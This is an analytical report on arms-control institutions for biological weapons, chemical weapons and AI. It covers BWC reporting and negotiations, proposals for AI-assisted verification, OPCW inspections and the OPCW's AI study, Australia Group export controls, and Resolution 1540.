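Without inspections, the main source of official information is the annual reports that governments submit, called confidence-building measures. These cover topics such as laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine production, disease outbreaks and relevant laws. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*.

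The parties disagree on whether they have to submit these reports. They originally called the reports "politically binding", and *BWC confidence building measures* notes that some parties read this as an obligation and others only as encouragement. Before 2021, at most half of the parties submitted a report in any given year.

SIPRI's *Preventing biological weapons proliferation* (2026), from a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives figures up to mid-2025:

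| Reporting record | Parties | Share of 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year since 2020 | 60 | 32% |
| Some years since 2020 | 76 | 40% |
| Only before 2020 | 18 | 10% |
| Never | 35 | 19% |

In August 2025 the head of the treaty's support unit described positive trends in participation, especially among states reporting for the first time (CBW Events, 2025). SIPRI attributes most of the missing reports to a lack of staff and administrative continuity rather than to political resistance. Several ministries usually hold the information, and the official who compiles it controls little of it.

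Better participation would not reveal a secret programme, because a government hiding one would leave it off the form. Even honest reports have gaps. Researchers at King's College London and VERTIC, a verification non-profit, mapped hypothetical routes to a biological weapon and the signs each would leave. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the existing measures did not always capture those signs.

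No institution has the job of analysing what states submit. The BWC Implementation Support Unit receives the reports and makes them available, organises meetings and helps governments that ask. It began in 2006 with three staff, and the 2022 review conference added a fourth, while the OPCW has several hundred. Negotiators agreed in February 2026 that the BWC unit should grow, but left the number of posts blank.

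### The talks that end in December

The 2022 review conference set up the Working Group that is now trying to strengthen the treaty. It gave the group 60 days of substantive meetings over four years and required it to decide by consensus. The mandate covers seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
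- national implementation
- help for victims under Article VII
- organisation and finance

It also asks for recommendations on two new mechanisms, one to give scientific advice and the other to support peaceful cooperation under Article X.

The scientific mechanism would have a large Review Group, open to all parties, and a smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts serving in a personal capacity. The experts could work with temporary groups on particular subjects, which would normally need 60 days' notice to meet. The Review Group would report to the parties every year. The mechanism would give governments a regular way to assess developments such as AI-designed viruses, which the chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, raised when he opened the August 2026 session. For now, governments rely on less formal briefings. UNODA's programme for that week included a briefing where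 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were due to tell delegates what their systems could do.

The cooperation mechanism would have a steering group, a wider advisory group and a fund. Negotiators have kept the rules for the two mechanisms very similar because some states will accept scientific advice only in a package that gives equal weight to cooperation.

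By the end of the August session, delegations had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, up from about 75% in February, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure overstates how close they are to a final agreement because it measures only the amount of text, and Meyer warned in February that the remaining text might be the most difficult. All agreement is also provisional, so if the report as a whole fails, no state has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted.

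#### Who decides, and who pays

The Working Group decides by consensus, and states disagree about how far that rule should apply to the bodies the group creates. Defenders say multilateral agreements depend on consensus, while critics say it gives every state a veto. Some delegations want even the scientific experts to report by consensus, though many of these would accept a report that sets out differing views. Members of other scientific bodies said at a UNIDIR event in August that openly recording dissent is legitimate and often more useful than forcing agreement.

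The same dispute affects the annual Meeting of States Parties. If that meeting could make decisions, it might fix a problem within a year. Otherwise the problem might have to wait five years for a review conference, which is a long time when AI models change every few months. Meyer told delegations that the 2027 conference may have to put some measures into effect immediately, because otherwise they could be delayed until the next one in 2032.

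But the annual meeting was unable to hold substantive discussions in 2023 or 2024, according to CBW Events (2025). In December 2025, Russia blocked the agenda and the meeting lasted one day. Giving the meeting more powers would not help much if a single state could still stop it from starting work.

Negotiators also disagree about who may pay for cooperation. In August the United States objected to accepting money from donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union, although every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. India pointed out that the original plan was to finance the fund from compulsory contributions, and that states had already moved to voluntary ones for the sake of consensus.

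Sanctions, which the negotiators call unilateral coercive measures, are closely tied to the older dispute over transfers. Importing countries want to challenge export refusals, while exporting countries want to keep control of the decision. Delegations agreed on part of the wording in August, but NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* still describes transfer controls as deeply contested.

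#### Whether verification could be binding

The parties broadly agree that the 2027 review conference should set up another working group, this time on compliance and verification. So even if the December session succeeds, it will lead to more talks about verification, not an inspection system.

The parties disagree about what those talks may consider. The 2022 mandate refers to "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase the parties chose to keep their options open. Some delegations argue that verification cannot work unless it is binding, while others would combine binding rules with voluntary ones. The United States again raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in August.

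In February the United States had also proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which cover the ban and the destruction of old stocks. Some states want it to cover Article X as well, so that they can hold others to their promises of cooperation. Others pointed out that the treaty contains further prohibitions, most obviously in Article III. In August, a compromise based on the wording of Article I settled almost all the remaining points on scope and methods.

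#### The Tianjin guidelines

Disagreement over a single verb can hold up the talks. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are voluntary principles for scientists' codes of conduct, drawn up by Tianjin University in China, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. In an earlier draft, the parties would "endorse" the guidelines. In the October 2025 version they would "welcome" them as one useful model, and by August 2026 the verb was "acknowledge".

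At the August session the United States proposed deleting the sentence. Iran suggested "take note" instead, Russia opposed the American position, and China said it could accept nothing stronger than "acknowledge". CBW Events does not record a reason for the American objection or a settlement. None of these wordings would make the guidelines binding. The dispute suggests that national rivalry can prevent agreement even on voluntary advice that American experts helped to write.

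#### What happens if the talks fail

CBW Events reports that most delegations support the package and that Iran and Russia are the two that have raised objections in recent sessions. Its daily accounts show that the United States was also at times alone or nearly alone in its position, for example on donors and on wording about the geographical and gender balance of experts.

On the last day of the August session, Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement in December but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". He said the parties would then return to where they stood in 2021, before they agreed to hold the talks, and would not repeat the effort.

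Bencini helped to create the process and so had an interest in a deal, but the concern is reasonable. CBW Events doubts that many states would pay for another four years of talks after a failure, and says individual delegates have begun to discuss other forums. As of late November 2026, the final session had not met. The annual meeting follows on 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

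### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because American governments had resisted verification proposals since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel urged the other parties to treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical content. He suggested the United States might supply AI tools to poorer countries, which would help them with their reports and promote American technology.

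The United States has given few details since. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, notes that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no plan accompanied it. In December 2025, American officials did not submit a paper to the Working Group but held a lunchtime event, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed possible uses of AI. These included helping states fill in their reports, flagging potentially problematic research, detecting outbreaks early and improving the screening of DNA orders. He said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end of his speech.

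In August 2026, the United States and Germany organised an event on AI tools for implementing the convention. According to its description, the event would cover "near-term, practical applications" and leave other opportunities until models are more mature and more useful data is available. This approach is more realistic than the 2025 speech, but it does not provide a verification system.

#### What such a system might detect

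In theory, AI could search satellite images, scientific publications and states' own reports for patterns worth investigating. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that it could also search genomic data for signs of unusual genetic engineering. These methods could connect small clues that no analyst would have time to compare.

A narrower project in Hamburg, VERIBIO, uses an AI model to check whether the bacteria in an industrial process still match their expected "fingerprint", according to UNIDIR. A mismatch might mean that someone has substituted a strain that produces a harmful agent. The researchers want to run this check without revealing the manufacturer's confidential details, which would answer one of the American objections of 2001. But the project is at an early stage, and the method would work only in plants that let the monitors in.

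#### False alarms

SIPRI doubts that an algorithm could reliably identify violations, because peaceful and prohibited research often look the same and much of the public data is incomplete or easy to misread. The rarity of violations makes this worse. Suppose that 10,000 sites in the world do work that could serve a weapons programme, and that five of them secretly do so. Suppose also that an AI system flags 90% of the guilty sites and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent ones:

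- real violations flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- innocent sites flagged: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About 96% of the alarms would be false. The system would have to flag no more than about one innocent site in 2,200 for even half of its alarms to be real. The numbers are invented, but any system looking for a few violations among thousands of lawful laboratories would face the same problem.

False alarms would be tolerable if an inspectorate could visit, say, a hundred sites and clear most of them. The BWC has no inspectorate, and SIPRI points out that it also lacks agreed procedures for states to assess, contest or act on an AI finding. AI would therefore be most useful to the kind of institution that the parties have failed to create.

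#### Data and trust

A government with a secret programme would not publish data about it, and might publish misleading data. More revealing information, such as laboratory records, belongs to governments and companies that have reasons to protect it. Better software cannot solve this problem unless states agree to provide access, and they were already disputing access in 2001.

States would also have to trust whoever built the system. If an American model's output suggested that a government had violated the convention, that government could claim the developers had chosen the data to produce that result. In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Annett (2026) calls for purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit, with people making the final judgements. SIPRI warns that without shared standards for choosing data and checking models, AI could increase disagreement.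 At the December 2025 event, an NGO representative asked how to test such a system and keep confidence in it. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped the questions.

Using AI for paperwork raises fewer of these problems. The annual reports arrive in mixed formats, including scanned forms and free text, and SIPRI suggests that language models could turn them into comparable data. Officials could use the same tools to spot inconsistencies in their own reports before sending them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can help parties compare information but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. If SIPRI is right that most missing reports result from staff shortages, these tools could help some of the 35 states that have never submitted a report to do so. However, a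 ministry with few staff may also lack the digital records the tools need.

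## What can be learned from the inspection system for chemical weapons?

Unlike the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has an inspectorate, the OPCW, which began work in The Hague when the convention took effect in 1997. The CWC has 193 members. The OPCW employs roughly 500 people on a budget of around €80 million a year. In the years before the Covid-19 pandemic, it carried out 241 industry inspections annually. People who want an international agency for biology or AI often cite it as a model. How well the model would transfer depends on how much the inspection system relies on the fact that armies need chemical weapons by the tonne and have to make them in factories.

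### A ban by purpose, with three lists

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* bans toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) according to their intended use, as the BWC does with biological agents. For example, it allows a waterworks to store chlorine but bans an army from putting it in a bomb.

Inspectors could not monitor every chemical with a possible hostile use, so the treaty uses three lists, called schedules, to determine what governments declare and what the OPCW inspects. Any poison made to hurt people is a banned weapon, even if it is not on a schedule.

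Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. It also includes two toxins from living organisms, ricin and saxitoxin, which the BWC bans as weapons too. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make on a large scale, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War now used to make plastics.

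A fourth group of sites makes large amounts of organic chemicals that are not on any list. UK government guidance for British companies (2016) explains that these plants matter because their equipment is versatile enough to make other things.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have adjusted rules that got in the way of medicine. Originally, the sending and receiving governments both had to notify the OPCW 30 days before any Schedule 1 chemical crossed a border. Since 1999, they have been able to transfer up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes without the wait, as long as they report it by the time of the transfer.

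### From declaration to inspection

Suppose a company makes an ink ingredient that is also a weapons precursor listed in part B of Schedule 2. The government must declare the company's plant only if it makes more than one tonne of the chemical a year. The declaration must give the site's address and main activities, how much of the chemical it makes, and for what purpose. If the plant makes more than 10 tonnes a year, the OPCW may also carry out routine inspections there.

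A company can't avoid an inspection by cutting production, because the OPCW looks at the previous three calendar years. A plant that made 12 tonnes in 2026 would remain open to inspection through 2029, even if it made only 6 tonnes a year from then on. Planned production also counts. A government must declare expected production at least 60 days before the year begins and report actual production within 90 days after it ends.

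| Chemicals at the site | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Minimum notice | Maximum length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, one toxic chemical with stricter limits | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
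| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

*Thresholds*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), describes the inspection thresholds as generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 but less than seven for Schedule 3. For Schedule 1, every declared site is open to inspection, but a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to be declared. The treaty's drafters wanted to prevent arsenals, and an assassin would need far less than the amounts that trigger routine inspections.

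At the ink plant, the inspectors look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals, compare production with the declaration, and check that nobody has diverted the precursor to a weapons programme. They can examine records and take samples. The OPCW may visit the same plant at most twice a year.

Most large chemical plants are inspected much less often. The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals by weighted random selection. The treaty caps each country's yearly inspections of these sites at three plus 5% of the number declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites would receive at most eight inspections a year. One with 1,000 would receive at most 20, so the average plant there would have no more than a 2% chance of inspection in any year.

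The inspection system depends on national law, because the treaty binds governments and not companies. On 30 December 1999, more than two and a half years after the treaty entered into force, the United States published rules setting out which of its plants were open to inspection (Federal Register, 1999).

### How the system protects trade secrets

A competitor could learn a lot from an inspector's notes, so the treaty limits both what inspectors see and what the OPCW passes on. For a Schedule 2 plant, the government and the OPCW normally agree on detailed procedures in advance. The inspectors concentrate on the declared part of the site. If they ask to see other areas, the host can use "managed access" and cover equipment or put away documents, as long as it addresses the inspectors' concern another way.

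Other governments receive only part of the declaration. If they ask about the ink plant, OPCW staff can tell them its name, its address, which listed chemical it makes and what its main activities are. The treaty does not require staff to share the plant's production capacity, yearly output or customers. The OPCW's confidentiality duties are in a separate annex, and the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that the annexes are as legally binding as the articles.

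### Inspections at short notice

Because routine inspections cover only declared sites, the treaty also allows any member to request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the BWC, by contrast, any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block an investigation.

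The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country, and must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of its arrival. If the two sides disagree about the boundary of the area, they can negotiate for up to 72 hours more, so a determined host could keep the inspectors outside for four and a half days. During that time the inspectors can watch the exits and inspect vehicles, but they may not search people or private passenger cars leaving the site. These limits are tolerable for weapons measured in tonnes, but they would be a serious weakness for pathogens or software, because someone could carry out a vial or a memory stick in a pocket.

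No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. The likely reasons are political. An accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source, and an inspection that found nothing would help the accused. The accused might also respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser. Supporters can argue that the threat of an inspection deters cheating even if no state ever requests one. This is hard to test, and the threat becomes less convincing each time a state suspects a violation but doesn't request an inspection.

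### Why companies and governments joined

The chemical industry was unusually supportive of an inspection system that would let foreign inspectors into its plants. Companies did not want to be associated with poison gas. They also influenced the system's design, because industry experts advised the negotiators and some firms hosted trial inspections, which helps explain the detailed rules on trade secrets. American drug companies later resisted routine visits under the proposed protocol to the BWC. They had more to fear from sampling than chemical companies did, since a few cells from a production strain could reveal much of what makes a process valuable.

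Chemical companies also stood to lose sales if their government stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, a rule that the OPCW's governing bodies have reaffirmed, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. Since April 2000, members have also been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. A non-member can still buy Schedule 3 chemicals, but its government has to certify who will use them and for what, and promise not to pass them on.

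The main American chemical industry association warned that staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention could cost the US up to $600 million a year in exports. The US Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force. The association had an interest in a large estimate, but it was campaigning for more regulation of its own members, so its warning is more persuasive than a similar claim from a company seeking an exemption.

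Membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention has grown from 87 states in 1997 to 193. Its restrictions on trade with non-members are unlikely to explain all of this growth, as the Biological Weapons Convention has reached 189 members without any. The restrictions probably mattered most to countries with a chemical industry and no strong military reason to stay out. Egypt and North Korea have not joined despite them, and Israel has signed but never ratified. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes.

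### The record

The OPCW's clearest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The treaty gave its original members ten years, until 2007, to destroy theirs. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States, the last of the eight, in July 2023. Inspectors monitored the work and confirmed the results. The work finished 16 years late, but no other treaty has eliminated an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

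#### Syria

After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and by June 2014 it had handed over the last of its declared stock. But chemical attacks continued, some with chlorine and some with sarin, and OPCW investigators later attributed several of them to the Syrian air force. Syria's original declaration had been incomplete, and for years inspectors could not resolve the gaps. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave OPCW teams access to sites that Assad's officials had never declared.

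Syria was able to hide part of its programme even though chemical weapons are stockpiled in tonnes, but the OPCW's member states could still respond afterwards. In 2018 they voted, over Russia's objections, to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. They could take both decisions because the OPCW's rules allow a two-thirds majority to settle matters of substance when members fail to reach consensus.

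#### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a discarded container of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples from Salisbury but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison.

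No schedule listed Novichok agents at the time. Using them as a weapon was already illegal, but governments had no duty to declare them as scheduled chemicals. Members can change the schedules without amending the whole treaty. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and if it recommends the change, members have another 90 days to object. The change normally takes effect 180 days after the OPCW announces its approval, so an uncontested proposal takes about a year. If a member objects, the full membership decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary.

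In November 2019, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add new groups of nerve agents to Schedule 1, the first chemicals they had ever added. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that the OPCW found to be similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list. Attackers can switch from a listed chemical to a similar unlisted one faster than governments can revise a schedule, so the convention's ban on any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon matters more than its lists.

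### The OPCW's work on AI

AI could make this problem worse by helping people find chemicals that no list includes. In 2022, researchers showed that drug-discovery software could also propose thousands of molecules predicted to be highly toxic.

The OPCW's scientific advisers have followed such developments for more than a decade, and the organisation has recently given them much more attention. In October 2024 it held a conference on AI with Morocco in Rabat, which 190 people from 46 member states attended. According to OPCW (2025), the participants stressed that developing countries should share in the benefits of the technology. A temporary working group of 15 experts from 14 countries then spent 2025 studying AI's effects on the treaty. The European Union and the United States helped pay for its work. In June it met at an AI centre in Shanghai (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025).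 Cooperation was probably easier here than at the BWC talks, where American and Chinese diplomats later disagreed over a single verb, because technical advice commits governments to less.

The working group's final report, published in March 2026, finds that AI has weakened one of the protections against chemical weapons. Making a nerve agent has always required practical experience, controlled ingredients and specialised equipment, but AI tools can now do part of the planning that used to need an experienced chemist. The tools do not provide the ingredients, and the group does not claim that an untrained person could make a weapon with AI tools.

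The group was also concerned about "cloud laboratories", which use robots to carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. It cites a RAND count of 15 organisations that offer such services. A customer might design a molecule with AI and have a distant laboratory make it, without buying the ingredients or equipment. The group therefore warns that monitoring purchases "may provide only a partial picture". Small-scale chemistry may be losing some of the features that made chemistry easier to monitor than biology, although a military stockpile would still need a chemical plant.

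The report makes 16 recommendations. Some are for the OPCW's own work. They include hiring AI specialists and using AI to turn members' declarations into searchable data and look for inconsistencies, with staff checking the results. Others deal with misuse, including a register of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and a set of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries, for national authorities to watch for.

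The group suggests using AI to map chemicals that resemble known weapons, along with new ways of making them from unlisted ingredients. The map could help the OPCW anticipate the next Novichok, but it would also be valuable to an attacker. The OPCW has long experience of keeping companies' secrets, but this map would be far more dangerous if leaked than a production figure.

The OPCW also has little power to act on the advice. The working group acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and suggests that it contribute to certification standards and take part in wider discussions. The OPCW could warn a software company about the risks, but could not require the company to check its customers.

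### Which features would work for biology and AI?

Two of the chemical system's advantages disappear in biology and AI. The first is that quantity indicates purpose. The ink plant's 12 tonnes matter because a military programme would need a lot of precursor, while a small amount is probably harmless. A small sample of a pathogen, however, can grow into a large one. In theory, a single harmless bacterium that divides every half hour could become 2⁴⁸ cells, or about 280 trillion, in a day. In practice it would run out of food long before then, but a threshold in kilograms would still be a poor guide to what a laboratory could have next week. Software is even harder to measure this way, because copying a model costs almost nothing.

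Chemical weapons inspectors can compare what went into a plant with what came out. If 12 tonnes of precursor arrived and the operators can account for only 9, the inspectors know to ask about the other three. The same comparison would miss a few cells taken from a culture, because the loss is too small to measure, and it would miss a copied AI model, because the original stays in place.

The table compares each feature of the chemical system.

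| Feature of the CWC | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by purpose | Yes, and the BWC already has one | Yes for what a state does with a model, but not for a model with many uses |
| Thresholds by quantity | No | No for copies; possibly for the computing power used in training |
| Declaration of sites | Partly, for high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and DNA suppliers | Partly, for developers of the largest models |
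| Accounting for missing material | No | No |
| Challenge inspections | Partly, though evidence is easier to remove | Weakly, since a copy could be anywhere |
| Protection of trade secrets | Yes, but samples reveal more | Yes, but a leaked model is the whole product |
| Trade limits on non-members | Yes for DNA and equipment | Yes for hardware and hosted services, but not for published open-weight models |
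| Lists that members can update | Yes, with care over what they publish | Partly, as tests of what a model can do |
| Decisions by majority vote | Yes | Yes |

Declarations work better than the other technical features because some important activities still happen in identifiable places. Relatively few companies make gene-length DNA, and training a leading AI model takes a large data centre. A government could require these companies and data centres to register. But declaring where a model was trained would be of little use once copies were on thousands of private computers. An undeclared DNA supplier still has to make and ship a physical product, which is one reason the chemical inspection system fits biology better than it fits AI.

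Updating a list is also riskier in biology than in chemistry. The CWC's schedules are public, and chemical companies need them to know what to declare. DNA suppliers need a similar list of sequences of concern, but fully explaining why each one is dangerous could help someone cause harm. A list of forbidden AI models would soon be out of date, so governments would have to agree on tests instead and revise them much faster than the CWC's schedules, which take a year or more to change.

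The chemical system offers lessons for biology and AI even if, as a sceptic could argue from the table, they lack the very features that made it work. The best evidence comes from plants that make no listed chemical, which the OPCW inspects because of what their equipment could make. Vaccine factories present the same difficulty. Governments and companies accepted these visits, so the members of a treaty can agree to inspect a dual-use capability without first finding a suspicious substance. When the OPCW investigated the attacks in Salisbury and Syria, it also relied on trusted laboratories, trained investigators and a mandate to report, none of which depends on chemicals being easy to weigh.

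The reply is convincing about institutions but less so about detection. Sarin in a pesticide factory has almost no innocent explanation, whereas finding a pathogen in a vaccine plant would often prove little. For AI, an inspector could test a model and examine the developer's safeguards, but could not show that nobody had kept an unprotected copy. A biological or AI inspectorate would therefore provide less assurance than the OPCW, which itself failed to uncover everything Syria had hidden.

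Majority voting may be the most useful feature to copy, and it does not depend on the technology being regulated. It allowed the OPCW's members to act on Syria despite Russian opposition. But the CWC's negotiators wrote it into the treaty, so each state accepted it on joining. The BWC's members would have to adopt it by consensus, and those that benefit from a veto have little reason to give it up.

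## How have countries coordinated export controls and national laws without a new treaty?

Governments that cannot agree on a new treaty can still coordinate their national laws, and they have done so in two ways. The Australia Group, an informal club with limited membership, agrees on detailed lists of sensitive goods, which each member then writes into its own export law. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, requires every state to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, but is vague about what those laws must contain.

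### The Australia Group

*40th Anniversary of the Australia Group* (Wong, 2025) traces the group to 1985, when Australia called a meeting after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. The group has grown from 15 founding members to 42 countries and the European Union, and India, the newest member, joined in 2018 (Australia Group, 2025). China and Russia do not belong, although China has had its own export-control list for biological goods since 2002.

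Participation is voluntary and not based on a treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts five common lists, which cover ingredients for chemical weapons, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Exporters need permission to export a listed item, and each government decides for itself whether to grant it.

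Countries outside the Australia Group can also use its lists. They can copy them, or they can become "adherents" by formally telling the chair that they will follow the group's lists and guidelines. Albania and Montenegro became adherents in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan in 2015 (Australia Group, 2026). Formal adherence has grown slowly, but this count leaves out countries that use the lists without declaring it.

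Members also try not to undercut one another. When one refuses an export licence, it notifies the rest. Under the group's guidelines, another member must consult the one that refused before approving an essentially identical sale, but it can still approve the sale afterwards. For equipment, "essentially identical" means a machine of similar performance going to the same recipient.

This is a working example, among governments, of the shared refusals that made a large difference in the calculation with five orders, and it has similar weaknesses. A buyer can try a supplier in a country outside the group, or apply through a company that no member has refused before. The rule also does not apply to refusals under "catch-all" powers, which let a government stop an unlisted item because of its likely use.

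### A DNA synthesiser, from the list to the customer

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), issued on 1 October, covers more DNA synthesisers than before. The earlier entry covered only machines designed to make chains of more than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5%. The new entry lowers the limit to 500 bases and drops the condition about errors, so it now includes, for example, an automated benchtop synthesiser that can make DNA up to 1,000 bases long. The limit depends on the length of DNA a machine can make, not on how much it produces.

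The new entry has no legal force until a member enacts it. If the manufacturer is German, EU law applies. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the EU's 500-base limit took effect on 20 November 2026, more than 13 months after the date on the group's list.

An American manufacturer may face a different rule. In 2021 the US entry used the older limits of 1,500 bases and 5% errors, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce expands export controls related to certain life sciences software*. The US does not appear to have published a rule adopting the lower limit. If the older entry still applies, it does not require the American company to get a licence for the same machine, though US law can still require one when an exporter knows that the buyer is involved in weapons work.

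The rules also depend on the destination. The German company could generally ship to Japan, the United Kingdom or the United States under a standing EU authorisation for close partners. That authorisation does not cover Argentina, India or South Korea, although all three are members of the Australia Group. The United States, by contrast, exempted Argentina and South Korea when it introduced its licence requirement for synthesiser software. EU sanctions prohibit the sale to Russia, with some exceptions.

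German officials would therefore normally have to consider an individual application to export the machine to a university in India. They would ask what the university wants the machine for, whether it is a credible user, whether someone might divert the machine, and whether another member has refused a similar sale. They could approve the export, approve it with conditions, or refuse it and notify the other members.

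Once the machine arrives, the licence does little to control what people make with it. Control then depends on India's own laws, the safeguards built into the machine, and any duty on the manufacturer to screen sequences. India belongs to the Australia Group, but the group's standards apply to exports rather than domestic sales, and India has no dedicated rules for making or selling synthetic DNA.

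#### How quickly members enact the lists

Members can move fast when they agree. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021), they discussed a control on synthesiser software in May 2021 and adopted it by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless someone objects. The decision became final on 6 August, and the US rule followed on 5 October. By comparison, the parties to the chemical weapons treaty took 27 months after the Salisbury attack to add a new group of nerve agents to its schedules.

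But members do not enact each decision at the same time. The United States added automated peptide synthesisers, which make short chains of the building blocks of proteins, to its export controls in December 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). The EU published its update nearly 11 months later, in November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). However, the EU appears to be ahead on the 500-base limit. During such gaps, an exporter in one member country needs a licence to sell a machine that a competitor in another can sell without one.

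American companies opposed the peptide control before the group adopted it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS adopts new chembio controls, finalizes automated peptide synthesizers rule* (2024) reports that they feared it would damage US technological leadership while doing little to prevent biological weapons. A common list partly addresses their concern about competition because companies in other member countries must eventually follow the same rule, but it gives less protection against competitors in China.

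### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, soon after it emerged that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology through a network. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member without signature or ratification. Some governments objected that the Council's 15 members were making law for all other states.

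The resolution forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also make it illegal for such actors to develop, acquire or use these weapons. The resolution also requires states to secure sensitive materials and control their movement across borders, including exports and goods in transit. These duties go further than the Australia Group, which deals with exports and leaves domestic security to each member.

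The resolution's weakness is that it requires states to adopt "appropriate effective" measures without defining them. It encourages states to draw up control lists but does not supply one, referring instead to items covered by existing treaties, multilateral arrangements and national lists. A government looking for a detailed list of biological equipment is likely to turn to the Australia Group's, so the group's technical work helps define what the resolution covers in practice.

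A committee of the Security Council's 15 members oversees the resolution, helped by a small group of experts. The committee's mandate runs until November 2032. States report to it on their laws, and the experts record these in a table for each country, called a matrix. The committee also matches requests for help with governments and organisations that offer it. It has no inspectors and cannot punish a state for having no law.

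By 2022, about 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least one report. This is a much better record than for the BWC's annual reports, but the two are not equivalent, because a state is counted here even if its only report is now 20 years old. The matrices also mainly record which laws exist, so the committee cannot tell from an entry for a biological export law whether customs officers can recognise a synthesiser.

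After a comprehensive review in 2016, the Security Council asked states to pay more attention to enforcement, securing materials and export controls. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which NTI produced with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gives some idea of the gaps in biology. It assessed 195 countries and found that 94% had no national oversight of dual-use research. This figure is only a proxy for compliance, since Resolution 1540 does not explicitly require research oversight, and some countries will have passed laws since 2021. Still, if so few countries oversee the most sensitive research, it is unlikely that many control the misuse of biology well.

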